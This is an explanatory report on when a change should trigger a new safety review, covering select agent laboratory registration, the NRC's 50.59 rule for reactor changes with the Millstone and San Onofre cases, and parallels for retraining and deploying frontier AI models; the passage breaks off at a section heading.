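# When a Change Should Trigger a New Safety Review: Reactors, High-Hazard Laboratories and AI Development

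## Triggered review and periodic review: the basic terms

A triggered review is a safety review required because something has changed since the last one. A periodic review takes place at a fixed interval whether or not anything has changed. Regulators of nuclear reactors and of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens use both, and AI companies and legislators have begun to write both into their rules for the most capable AI models.

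Later reviews are needed because an approval covers a facility or an AI model only as it was when an inspector or testing team examined it and judged it acceptably safe. If the operator then replaces a pump, brings in a new organism or trains the model further, the approval still describes the earlier state. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit conclusion about an AI system may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Most changes make no difference to safety, and re-examining everything after each one would bring work to a halt, so somebody has to decide in advance which changes require a new review.

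### One laboratory, two pathogens

One example is a hypothetical university laboratory with permission under US law to work on *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularaemia. The bacterium is a "select agent", one of the pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to human, animal or plant health. To get permission, the laboratory filed a form with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the US health and agriculture departments run jointly. The form lists the agents, the people with access to them, the work and the rooms. After inspectors visited to check this information, the programme issued a certificate of registration. Under eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments* (the eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations), the certificate is valid for one physical location, specific agents and specific activities.

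The certificate and its supporting documents, such as the biosafety plan, are the laboratory's baseline. A baseline is the documented description and safety analysis that people compare a change against.

Now the laboratory wants to add *Yersinia pestis*, which causes plague. This is a material change, meaning one large enough, under a stated test, that an earlier safety judgement may no longer hold. The test here is whether the certificate lists the organism, which is crude but easy to apply. The trigger is the defined event or threshold that obliges someone to review again, and here it is the plan to add an unlisted agent.

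Because the definition of material change uses the word "may", a possibility is enough to trigger a review, and the review could still find plague work in this laboratory perfectly acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, drew the same distinction when it described its own rule on plant changes as a threshold for when a change needs approval, "rather than a safety or acceptability test" (NRC, 1997).

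Screening is a short check, made before any application, of whether a proposed change needs a full evaluation. A laboratory can do it in a minute by looking at its certificate. Screening a replacement part for a reactor takes engineering judgement, because the new part is never identical to the old one and somebody must decide whether the difference matters. If a laboratory's change needs a full evaluation, the laboratory must get prior approval, which is the regulator's consent before the change is made. Its responsible official applies for an amendment and waits for written notice, which may depend on an inspection or further documents.

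The certificate also expires after at most three years. Renewal normally involves a periodic review, which is a comprehensive check of all the registered rooms and documents, even if the laboratory has changed nothing.

The programme had 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024, according to its annual report. That year it approved 960 amendments that needed its review, compared with 21 renewals. More than half of the amendments, 551, modified an existing line of work, and 126 added a new one. Only 15 of the year's 196 inspections were mainly for an amendment, so the programme probably approved most amendments on documents alone.

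### What a rule has to settle

Any such rule must specify what a change is measured against, how large it must be to trigger a review, who judges it, what work pauses in the meantime, and how a skipped review would be discovered. In the laboratory's case, the change is measured against the certificate, and any new agent counts, however similar to the old one. The laboratory has to notice that it needs an amendment, and the government decides whether to grant it. The plague work waits for that decision while the approved tularaemia work goes on. If the laboratory skipped the application, inspections, some of them unannounced, would be the way to discover it.

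Changing the answer to one of these questions makes the rule work quite differently. The question of who judges causes the most trouble in practice, because a regulator cannot refuse a change that the operator has classed as too small to report.

Prior approval is the heaviest of several possible duties. Notification is lighter, because the operator must tell the regulator but need not wait for consent. Under the select agent rules, for example, a laboratory that loses its responsible official must tell the government immediately, though it may carry on only if it appoints an approved replacement. A duty to keep a record that inspectors can read later is lighter still.

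Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grades modifications by safety significance. Its guide for inspectors, *Licence Condition 22*, defines a modification as any alteration, including repairs, to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases (the documented arguments that a plant is safe). This definition is so wide that ONR would be overwhelmed if every modification needed its consent. So a change usually needs ONR's prior approval only if it could significantly affect a radiological hazard or if it alters the basis of the licence. If a change requires an update to the safety case but does not alter its conclusions, the operator should inform ONR. Minor changes do not normally go to ONR, but the operator keeps a register of modifications and inspectors check samples of them.

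Inspectors also check that the operator graded the change by its unmitigated consequence, meaning what would happen if the change went wrong and no safety system intervened. Otherwise, an operator could call almost any change minor by arguing that existing protections would catch the fault.

Prior approval can prevent a bad change, and notification gives the regulator a chance to intervene early. A record only helps someone find the mistake afterwards, which is enough if a valve was mislabelled but of little use if a pathogen has escaped.

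British nuclear licences also require periodic review, through a separate condition. ONR's *LC 15* describes arrangements that include short-term reviews (for instance, annual ones), a full review perhaps every ten years, and an exceptional review after an incident. The full review compares the plant with current standards for new plant and looks for ageing that may limit its life. Ageing would never trigger a review that depends on somebody proposing a change, and neither would a new scientific finding that undermines an old calculation. The exceptional review falls under the periodic condition but is a triggered review, prompted by an event rather than a plan.

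### What a reactor operating licence is

A reactor operating licence is a government's permission to run a particular plant on a particular site under stated conditions. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the two steps by which most American reactors now running obtained theirs. The company first applied for a construction permit and later for the operating licence. At each step it submitted a safety analysis report, which describes the reactor's design and possible accidents and gives the analysis showing that they are acceptable. The final version also covers operating and emergency procedures. NRC staff review the application and record their findings in a safety evaluation report, and an independent advisory committee gives a second opinion. The law requires a public hearing before the construction permit. At the operating stage, people whose interests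 the licence might affect can request one.

The baseline for a reactor is its licensing basis, which the eCFR defines to include the NRC's regulations and orders, the licence conditions, any exemptions and the technical specifications (the plant's binding operating limits). It also includes the design information in the most recent safety analysis report and any promises still in force that the company made in letters to the regulator.

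This baseline changes over time. When a change needs prior approval, the NRC gives that approval through a licence amendment, a formal change to the licence. NRC's *Power Reactor Operating Licenses and Technical Specifications* (2010), a running list of current licences, shows revision dates between June and August 2025 in its entries for both Arkansas units and Beaver Valley Unit 1. Operators can also make some changes without an amendment, under conditions set out in the eCFR.

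The licence runs for 40 years because, as the NRC explains, customers' bills typically paid off a power plant in about that time when Congress chose the term. Newcomers can mistake the term for a judgement about how long a reactor stays safe, but the expiry date was never meant to serve as a safety review.

### How developers make and alter an AI model

Unlike a reactor, an AI model has no site or pumps, and its developer can change it at many more points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages that overlap in practice.

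After collecting data, developers pre-train the model. They feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pre-training has traditionally accounted for most of a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

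Post-training is further training after the main run, and it can change a model's capabilities and behaviour. Developers may fine-tune the model on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. They typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Some researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model.

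Next the developer builds a system around the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Software called scaffolding lets a model plan, use tools and act over many steps. The system also has settings, the most important of which is how much computing power the model may use for intermediate reasoning before it answers. None of these additions or settings changes the model's weights.

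The developer then deploys the model inside the company, outside it, or both. It may release the model by selling access or by publishing the weights for download, and it cannot recall published weights. It continues to update the model after release.

The terms "new model class" and "modified model" recur in debates about AI triggers, but neither has a settled legal definition. A new model class comes from a new pre-training run, usually a larger or differently designed one, and developers expect it to have abilities that its predecessors lacked. A modified model is an existing model after more post-training, or the same weights with different tools, settings or safeguards. "Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general-purpose models, and laws often define it by training compute. A company's safety framework is its published policy on when it assesses severe risks and what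 it does about them.

The evidence suggests that new classes are not the only changes that matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used, and less from model size alone.

Internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, also complicates the choice of trigger. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the internal version of a model may differ sharply from the public one. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. An internal system may also have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. The risk may therefore be quite different even if the weights are nearly identical. Internal use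 before release is not rare. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among models that were apparently used this way. A review triggered at release would come too late to address risks from that earlier use.

Kwon and Casper add that internal systems have no release cycle to impose version numbers, so a company can fine-tune them continuously. Replacing a reactor's steam generator, by contrast, is a distinct change that the operator knows it has made. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that if models come to learn constantly, adjusting their weights as they go, there may no longer be a single "model" to use as a baseline.

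### The two errors a trigger can make

A trigger can miss a dangerous change or stop a harmless one. Brundage and colleagues use the statistical terms for these errors, false negatives and false positives.

The laboratory example shows both kinds of error. If the certificate had covered rooms and staff but not organisms, the same people could have switched from tularaemia to plague at the same bench without any review, which would have been a miss. In the other direction, dropping a line of work presumably makes a laboratory no more dangerous, yet the programme reviewed and approved 117 such removals in 2024.

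In AI, a single training-compute threshold can produce both errors. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below such a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing ones, expanding an existing model, and using far more computing power when the model runs. The threshold also covers a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, enough to strain the authorities that must supervise them.

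Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses, and lowering it would do the reverse. Reducing both requires a measure that tracks danger more closely. Brundage and colleagues treat pre-training compute as a proxy that went wrong because other uses of computing power grew in importance after rule-makers had settled on it. They also acknowledge that proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for companies than direct measures of capability, which is why regulators keep choosing them.

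How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the stakes, and simple arithmetic shows how strongly. Let *p* be the probability that a change has undone the earlier safety judgement, *d* the chance that a review would catch the problem, *L* the loss it would then avert, and *C* the cost of the review, delay included. A review is worth holding when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

If the possible loss is 10,000 times the cost of a review, and a review catches half of all problems, then a review is worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds 1 in 5,000. A well-set trigger for a high-hazard activity may therefore send thousands of harmless changes to review for each dangerous one, and a long run of uneventful reviews does not prove that the rule is too strict. However, this calculation treats the review cost *C* as fixed, although reviewers are few and every harmless case takes their attention from the rest. It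 also needs a value for *p*, and nobody has a good one for changes to AI models.

Periodic review limits the damage when a trigger misses a change, because the change can be caught at the next fixed date. One AI provider's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), combines the two kinds of review. The company reviews its risk assessments periodically and repeats them when, among other things, components are "significantly modified". Brundage and colleagues propose matching the method to the speed of change, with annual or semiannual assessment of a company's governance, triggered reviews of training runs and releases, and automated monitoring of whatever changes from day to day. Someone must still decide what "significantly" means. Financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, but Brundage and colleagues report that there is no consensus yet on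 how large a change in AI capability should reopen an assessment.

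## How US reactor rules decide which changes need approval

Since 1962, operators of American reactors have used a written test to decide whether a change is large enough to need the regulator's review. The test is section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, known in the industry as "50.59". The current text, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, allows an operator to alter its plant or procedures, or run a new test, without NRC approval if the change does not require an amendment to the technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria. Otherwise, the operator must obtain a licence amendment before going ahead.

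The operator applies the criteria itself. The NRC sees the results afterwards or not at all, so the rule's definitions matter a great deal.

### The safety report as baseline

The baseline is the final safety analysis report "as updated". This is narrower than the whole licensing basis because it leaves out the NRC's own safety evaluations and the promises operators have made in letters. When the NRC last rewrote the rule, it declined some commenters' requests to include such documents. But the NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), a guide for its inspectors, warns that a sound evaluation often requires looking at them.

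The safety report describes hardware, performance requirements and the calculations showing that equipment will do its job, and the rule covers changes to all three. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that introduced the present criteria, explains why. If calculations were exempt, an operator could revise an analysis, put the new version in the safety report, and later argue that a physical change needs no approval because it satisfies the revised analysis.

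Each change an operator makes becomes part of the baseline for the next one, even before the operator sends the NRC its next safety report update. Engineers therefore compare each proposed change with the plant as it now stands, not as the NRC first licensed it. This keeps the comparison accurate but also lets small changes accumulate.

### What counts as a change, test or experiment

A change is a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function (a job that the safety report relies on some equipment to do), the way staff perform or control that function, or an analysis showing that the equipment will perform it. Because the definition depends on function, an operator fitting a different type of bearing to a pump must check whether the pump will still deliver the output described in the safety report, even if the report never mentions the bearings.

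Temporary alterations count as changes, but maintenance does not. The inspectors' guide suggests telling them apart by whether the plant will return to the same configuration afterwards. A temporary alteration that supports maintenance needs a 50.59 review only if the operator expects it to last more than 90 days with the reactor at power. The NRC added in 1999 that taking a component out of service for a prolonged period seems to have the same effect as removing it.

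Operators must also evaluate changes that the NRC itself has prompted. The NRC gave the example of its requirement that plants be able to cope with a station blackout, a loss of alternating-current power. An operator might meet this requirement by connecting a new diesel generator to the plant's safety-related electrical system. That connection might make the electrical system more likely to fail, so the operator must still evaluate it, even though it meets an NRC requirement.

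Staff may discover that the plant differs from its safety report because of an old mistake. The NRC calls this a "de facto" change. The operator cannot get advance approval for a change that has already happened. If it wants to leave the plant as it is and revise the safety report to match, it evaluates that revision as the proposed change.

An activity counts as a test or experiment under the rule if it uses or controls equipment outside the bounds of the plant's design, or in a way that conflicts with the descriptions and analyses in the safety report. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, publishes the industry's main guidance on the rule, NEI 96-07. According to the draft that NEI sent to the NRC in February 2000, running the reactor with trial fuel assemblies would need a full evaluation if the safety report does not describe them, but gathering information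 without disturbing the equipment would not.

### Screening

Screening lets an operator exclude minor changes from full evaluation. Engineers first check whether another regulation already controls the change, as with emergency plans and quality assurance programmes. They then consider whether the change could adversely affect a design function, how staff perform that function, or an analysis. A change with no effect, or only good effects, needs no further evaluation under the rule. If the engineers cannot rule out an adverse effect, they must carry out the full evaluation.

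Searching the safety report for the name of the part being changed is a poor way to screen a change. The NRC warns its inspectors that such a search can miss indirect effects, because modifying one piece of equipment may alter the conditions in which another has to work.

When an operator fully evaluates a change and then makes it without approval, it must keep a written evaluation. At least every 24 months, it must also send the NRC a report that briefly describes each of these changes and summarises the evaluation. The report does not include changes that stopped at screening. Section 50.59 does not require a record of those changes, although under the inspectors' guide, operators should still keep one as part of their quality assurance programmes. A mistake made at screening is therefore harder for the NRC to find than a mistake in an evaluation.

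### The written evaluation and its eight criteria

A full evaluation must give reasons in writing, and a completed checklist is not enough. The inspectors' guide says that an independent reviewer should be able to follow the evaluation without consulting the person who prepared it. The evaluation of a minor change may be brief.

Engineers must evaluate each change separately unless the changes depend on one another, such as when a larger pump needs more cooling water. The NRC worried that operators might otherwise combine a change that improves safety with one that reduces it, and conclude that the pair needs no approval. For the same reason, engineers cannot offset an increase in how often an accident is expected to happen by reducing the harm it would cause.

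The operator must apply for a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

1. make an accident that the safety report analyses more than minimally more frequent;
2. make equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely to malfunction;
3. more than minimally worsen the consequences of an accident that the safety report analyses;
4. more than minimally worsen the consequences of a malfunction of equipment important to safety;
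5. create the possibility of an accident of a different type from any in the safety report;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the safety report;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
8. depart from a method of calculation that the safety report uses to establish the design or show that it is safe.

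"Consequences" in the third and fourth criteria means radiation doses to the public or to people on the site, such as control room staff.

An accident meets the fifth criterion only if it is about as credible as those already in the safety report. An accident that would require several independent equipment failures does not qualify. A new cause of an accident already in the report does not qualify either, though it may make that accident more frequent and so meet the first criterion.

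The sixth criterion concerns the result of an equipment failure more than how the equipment fails. A new pump might fail in a way the old one could not, but if the only effect is that the pump stops, and the safety report already covers a stopped pump, the result is not new. In NEI's contrasting example, if a vent line at the outlet of an emergency cooling pump malfunctioned, voids could form in the system and keep it from working properly.

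The seventh criterion protects three barriers in a power reactor: the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the cooling system, and the containment. Each has numerical limits, such as the containment's design pressure, and an operator can make many changes without reaching them. In one of the NRC's examples, a safety report states that backup pumps will deliver 700 gallons of water a minute to the steam generators after an accident, but tests show that they can deliver only 500. If the operator's analysis, using the same method as before, shows that 500 gallons keeps every barrier within its limits, the operator may keep the pumps as they are and put the lower figure in the safety report. Changing a limit always needs approval, even to make it stricter.

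Under the eighth criterion, a change to a calculation method is "conservative" if it brings the predicted result closer to the safety limit. Suppose that a containment has a pressure limit of 60 units and that the method in the safety report predicts a peak of 50 after an accident. The operator may modify the method without approval if the new version predicts 53. If it predicts 45, the operator needs approval, unless the difference falls within the method's normal margin of error. Although the plant hasn't changed, the calculation now shows five more units of room, which the operator could use to justify physical changes later. An operator may also switch to a different method if the NRC has already approved it for the intended use.

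### From "may be increased" to "more than minimal"

The rule originally required approval for even small increases in risk. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued it in 1962 and revised some of the criteria in 1968. Under the version the NRC replaced in 1999, an operator needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction "may be increased". It also needed approval if the change might create a different type of accident or malfunction, or if it reduced the "margin of safety" behind a technical specification. A change that met any of these tests involved an "unreviewed safety question".

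On a strict reading, "may be increased" covered even a slight increase. The industry's 1989 guidance, NSAC-125, was looser, and many operators based their procedures on it. NRC staff thought its process was generally sound but could not endorse the guidance because parts of it, including its treatment of increases in probability or consequences, were inconsistent with the rule. In 1997 the NRC concluded that its staff and the operators interpreted the same words differently.

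By then, problems at the Millstone plant in Connecticut had drawn attention to reactors that no longer matched their safety reports. The Commission ordered a revision of the rule in March 1998. It received 60 sets of comments on its proposal, most from the industry and six from individuals.

The NRC explained in its October 1999 final rule that the strict reading had imposed a significant burden with no clear safety benefit. It argued that minimal increases would not undermine its earlier licensing decisions. When it first licensed the plants, it had sorted accidents into broad frequency classes, such as those likely to happen once in a plant's life and those not likely to happen at all. A slight increase within such a broad class could not have changed the decision. The limits on radiation doses were also deliberately cautious.

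The revision also eased the burden of proof. It now covers changes that "would" create the possibility of a new type of accident, rather than those that "may" create one. The NRC explained that an operator no longer has to prove that a change creates no such accident, and must apply for an amendment only if it could reasonably conclude that the change does. The inspectors' guide takes the same approach to malfunctions, where there should be some reason to think they have become more likely.

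The NRC dropped the older term "unreviewed safety question" because people took it to mean that a change was unsafe, when it meant only that the change needed approval. It also dropped "margin of safety" because the rule had never defined it, and operators and officials had disagreed about its meaning for years. Many commenters wanted to delete the margin test without replacing it. The NRC refused, partly because technical specifications vary from plant to plant, and replaced the test with the seventh and eighth criteria. The seventh protects the limits that a plant must meet, and the eighth the caution built into the calculations.

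### What "minimal" means in numbers

The rule gives no figure for "minimal". The NRC called it a qualitative standard in 1999, and operators usually apply it through engineering judgement. Under the first two criteria, an increase is more than minimal only if engineers can discern it and attribute it to the change. Some commenters found the standard too vague and asked for numbers.

NEI 96-07 supplies them. The NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000) endorsed the November 2000 edition as an acceptable way to comply, while leaving operators free to propose other methods. The revised rule could not take effect until 90 days after the NRC approved guidance, so operators began to use it in early 2001.

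The February 2000 draft that NEI sent to the NRC treats an increase in an accident's frequency, where the operator calculates it, as minimal if it does not exceed 10 per cent, or if the resulting frequency stays below one in a million (or another threshold that applies to the plant). An increase in the likelihood that a component malfunctions is minimal if the likelihood no more than doubles. A change can meet this second threshold and still exceed the first. According to the draft, doubling the likelihood that the emergency power system fails would probably make a station blackout more than 10 per cent more frequent, so the change would need approval under the accident-frequency criterion.

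The most detailed test concerns radiation doses. Let *D* be the dose that the operator currently calculates for an accident, *L* the legal limit and *S* the guideline value, often lower, that NRC reviewers use for that type of accident. An increase is minimal if it is no larger than

0.1 × (*L* − *D*)

and if the new dose does not exceed *S*. In other words, a single change may use up a tenth of the remaining margin to the legal limit, provided that the dose stays within the guideline. The NRC illustrated the test in 1999 with the examples below. The doses are in rem, a unit of radiation dose. The first three are doses to the thyroid of a person at the edge of the site, with a legal limit of 300, and the last is a whole-body dose, with a limit of 5.

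| Accident | Dose before | Dose after | Increase | Tenth of remaining margin | Guideline | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel handling accident | 50 | 70 | 20 | 25 | 75 | No |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 25 | 29 | 4 | 27.5 | 30 | No |
| Fuel handling accident | 25 | 65 | 40 | 27.5 | 75 | Yes |
| Loss of coolant, control room staff | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | none given | Yes |

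In the two fuel handling accidents, one plant may go to 70 rem without approval while the other needs approval to reach 65, because the size of the increase matters as well as the final dose. In the control room example, the new dose is still legal, but the plant was already close to the limit and had little margin to use. The permitted increase shrinks as a plant approaches the limit, but seven maximum increases in a row would still use more than half of the original margin, unless they reached a guideline value first.

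Some commenters asked why an operator should need approval before the dose reached the limit. The NRC replied that the rule is meant to let it confirm an operator's assessment before the change takes effect, and that an increase all the way to the limit could not be called minimal. The choice of a tenth of the margin looks more like a convention. The NRC had offered three definitions, and most commenters preferred this one, while others suggested a fifth of the margin.

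The NRC also allows a fixed increase of about 0.1 rem, which it treats as within the error of the calculation. A plant with a calculated dose of 77 rem, already above a guideline of 75 rem, may therefore raise that dose to 77.1 rem without approval, but not to 77.2.

### A new material in a research reactor

Research reactors follow the same rule. The NRC's 2000 endorsement extended NEI 96-07 to them, with some adjustments. NRC's *Acceptance for Endorsement of Nuclear Energy Institute 21-06* concerns separate guidelines that NEI submitted in 2021 for research reactors and similar facilities.

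A hypothetical university reactor irradiates small metal samples in sealed capsules beside its core. Its safety report analyses what would happen if a capsule leaked. A chemist now wants to irradiate a salt that gives off gas when hot, and the safety report does not mention salts.

Unlike the unlisted organism in the select agent laboratory described earlier, the salt does not require approval just because it is unlisted. Reactor staff must find out whether irradiating it would take any equipment outside its design limits or conflict with the existing analyses. They would first check the technical specifications. If these forbade samples that can build up pressure, the university would need an amendment and could skip the rest of the test.

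If they contain no such ban, the staff screen the proposal. NEI's draft allows the staff to screen out an experiment that the safety report does not describe if the experiments it does describe bound the new one, meaning that they are at least as demanding in every relevant way. A new metal that heats up less and becomes less radioactive than the approved ones might be screened out. The salt is not, because the analysis of a leaking capsule assumed a solid sample and no internal pressure.

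The staff therefore write a full evaluation. They find that the salt would not make any accident in the safety report more frequent. Nor would it increase the consequences, because the dose from a leak would be lower than the dose the report calculates for the worst metal sample. But an overheated capsule could burst, and fragments could damage the cladding of the adjacent fuel. A single failure could cause this accident, and the safety report contains no accident of this kind. The experiment therefore meets the fifth criterion, and the university must obtain a licence amendment despite the lower calculated dose from a leak.

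The chemist could instead redesign the experiment. With a much smaller sample, in a capsule strong enough to hold all the gas the salt could release, a burst might no longer be credible. The staff would evaluate the new design from the beginning, because the capsule might be heavier or harder to cool. If it met none of the eight criteria, they could run the experiment without approval. They would have to keep the written evaluation for five years, and the university would include the experiment in its next report to the NRC. For a physical change to the reactor, they would have to keep the record until the licence ended.

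The example also shows how much the test depends on the imagination of the person applying it. If nobody on the staff had thought about gas, they could have treated the salt as another solid sample and screened it out.

### The 2026 proposal

The NRC (2026) announced a large package of proposed licensing reforms on 1 July 2026, including two changes to section 50.59. The package responds to President Trump's May 2025 executive order telling the agency to revise all its regulations. The changes were not yet law when the eCFR was updated on 9 July, so it still had the 1999 criteria. The public had 45 days from formal publication to comment.

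Probabilistic risk assessment models how equipment failures and other events could combine to cause an accident, and how often. NEI's guidance already lets operators use such models to estimate the frequency of a particular accident. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would also let them use two figures for the whole plant to show that a change does not meet the first or second criterion. Core damage frequency is the predicted frequency of serious damage to the fuel, and large early release frequency is the predicted frequency of a major escape of radioactive material soon after an accident begins.

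The choice of measure can determine whether a change needs approval. Suppose an accident happens on average once in 1,000 years of operation, and a change would make it 50 per cent more frequent, far above NEI's 10 per cent threshold. Suppose also that the safety systems fail to prevent core damage in only one in 10,000 such accidents. The change would then raise the core damage frequency by just one in 20 million a year. An operator could call this increase very small and go ahead without approval, as long as the change also preserved safety margins and defence in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection. Requiring approval and going ahead without it are both defensible, but going ahead depends heavily on the one-in-10,000 figure being right.

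The NRC argues that these models have matured since 1999 and that it already relies on them in areas such as maintenance and fire protection. They can reveal weaknesses that the traditional analysis misses, and they would direct attention to the changes that matter most. Operators could choose whether to use the new method. To use it, an operator would need a model that fully covers the proposed change and that the NRC has accepted in an earlier application. Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Changes to Reactor Licensing Regs* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the package as a whole "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The agency estimates that the package would save it and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

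In its 1999 decision, the NRC argued against much the same change, which commenters had requested. It said that section 50.59 deals with the accidents a plant was designed to withstand, while the risk figures also include more severe ones, so mixing the two would require a more fundamental rewriting of the rule. It also said that its guidance on these figures, Regulatory Guide 1.174, was meant for changes that NRC staff review and approve, not for changes that operators make on their own.

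The 2026 proposal deals with the first objection by leaving the other six criteria in place and using the risk figures to supplement the traditional analysis. The second objection is harder to answer. Prior acceptance gives some assurance about a model, but an operator can still enter the wrong assumptions about a new change, and nobody at the NRC would check the result before the change went ahead.

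The NRC has already accepted a risk-based alternative to the section 50.59 criteria for certain new reactor designs that do not use ordinary water as a coolant, in a guide announced in the Federal Register (2026) in June. The first of the 1999 objections is weaker for these reactors because risk assessment plays a larger part in their licensing basis from the start.

The other proposed change would loosen the eighth criterion. An operator could set up a programme for checking its computer models against data and measuring their uncertainty. Once the NRC had approved the programme for a type of calculation, the operator could adopt new methods that passed the programme's tests without seeking approval for each one. The NRC says that computing has improved enormously since operators of the older plants wrote their safety reports, and that the present rule discourages operators from adopting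 more accurate methods because doing so may require an amendment. It points to the US Food and Drug Administration, which issued guidance in 2023 on assessing the credibility of models. It also expects the change to help developers of new reactors, who will have little operating data at first and will need to update their methods as they gather more.

The main argument against the proposal again comes from the older documents. In 1999 the NRC called control of methods essential, especially because it was relaxing the other criteria at the same time. The containment example above shows its concern. Under the proposal, an operator with an approved programme could adopt the method that predicts a pressure of 45 instead of 50, then use the five extra units to justify a physical change. If the new method is more accurate, the extra room is real and the old rule kept operators from using it. But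 some of that room may have been covering errors that neither method captures, and the NRC would no longer review the new method before the operator relied on it.

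## When the operator judges its own change: Millstone and San Onofre

Section 50.59 leaves the first decision about a change to the company that wants to make it, much as AI companies decide for themselves whether a modified model needs new tests. Two American plants show how this can go wrong. At Millstone, the operator's practice gradually departed from its safety report. At San Onofre, the operator made errors in its written evaluation of a very large change and installed equipment that failed within a year.

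### Why operators judge their own changes

The NRC lets operators judge their own changes mainly because there are so many. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), operators carry out about 475 screenings and five full evaluations per reactor each year, or some 49,000 nationwide. Spending one working day on each would occupy more than 200 NRC staff full time. Operators also know their plants better than the regulator does, and they hold the design documents.

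The arrangement gives operators a reason to conclude that they need no approval. A licence amendment involves a detailed NRC review, public notice and a chance for the public to request a hearing. It also takes time. San Onofre's operator, Southern California Edison, applied in June 2008 for two narrow amendments connected with its new steam generators, and the NRC approved them almost exactly a year later. A company can avoid such delays by judging a change leniently or by designing it to satisfy the rule. The second is legitimate, but an outsider may struggle to tell the two apart.

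By the mid-1990s, the operator of Millstone Unit 1, in Connecticut, was routinely moving the entire reactor core into the spent fuel pool during refuelling, although the plant's safety report treated this as an unusual step. Inspections by the NRC and by operators in 1996 and 1997 found numerous differences between plants and their safety reports. Gradual drift in how a plant is run, like ageing, does not trigger a review if nobody recognises it as a change.

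San Onofre is a harder test of the rule, because everyone knew about the change and the operator followed the procedure.

### San Onofre's new steam generators

Units 2 and 3 at San Onofre, on the California coast, began commercial operation in 1983 and 1984. Each unit had two steam generators, heat exchangers about 65 feet tall. Hot water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water around them. The tube walls keep the radioactive water separate from the steam that drives the turbine.

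The original generators were wearing out, and in 2004 Edison hired Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build new ones. The new generators' tubes were made of a different alloy, which resists corrosion better but, as Utility Dive reported, transfers about 10 per cent less heat. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, weighed nearly 24 tons more, and had redesigned anti-vibration bars, which hold the tubes steady where they bend.

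Edison told the NRC in 2006 that it would replace the generators under section 50.59. Boguslaw Olech, an Edison engineer, called this the "major premise" of the project in *Improving like for like RSGs* (replacement steam generators), an article in Nuclear Engineering International. The article appeared in January 2012, the month one of the generators failed.

Edison had finished installing the Unit 2 generators in April 2010 and the Unit 3 generators in February 2011. On 31 January 2012, an alarm in the Unit 3 control room showed that radioactive water was leaking into the steam. The leak was about 75 gallons a day, half the licence's limit for full-power operation, but it was growing, and the operators shut the reactor down. In an internal review, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, senior NRC officials Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) put the dose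 to a member of the public at about 0.00005 millirem, compared with an annual limit of 100.

The damage inside was worse than the leak suggested. More than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had rubbed against their neighbours, and eight failed pressure tests, so they could have given way in some accidents. Unit 2, then out of service for refuelling, had two tubes with similar wear.

The cause was fluid-elastic instability, a vibration that can start when steam and water flow past a tube too fast for its supports to hold it still. Designers knew that tubes could vibrate out of the plane of their U-shaped bend and built supports to prevent this. They assumed that the same supports would prevent vibration within the plane, which was not known to have occurred in any steam generator before San Onofre.

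Mitsubishi had also used a computer model, FIT-III, that predicted slower flow and less steam in the mixture than the generators produced. It fed these results into its vibration calculations, which therefore greatly overstated the safety margin. Mitsubishi admitted that it had entered a wrong value into a computer code, but denied that this caused the failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials rejected some changes to crippled San Onofre generators* (2013). In its own analysis, Mitsubishi attributed the failure to inadequate requirements for ensuring that the bars held the tubes firmly, and NRC staff found this reasonable.

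Edison proposed to restart Unit 2 at no more than 70 per cent power for up to 150 days. In May 2013, an NRC licensing board ruled that the agency's process for deciding on a restart amounted to a licence amendment, which would have given the public a right to request a hearing. On 7 June, Edison announced that it would close both units permanently. The Commission later set the board's ruling aside because the closure had made it moot.

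### Errors in the written evaluation

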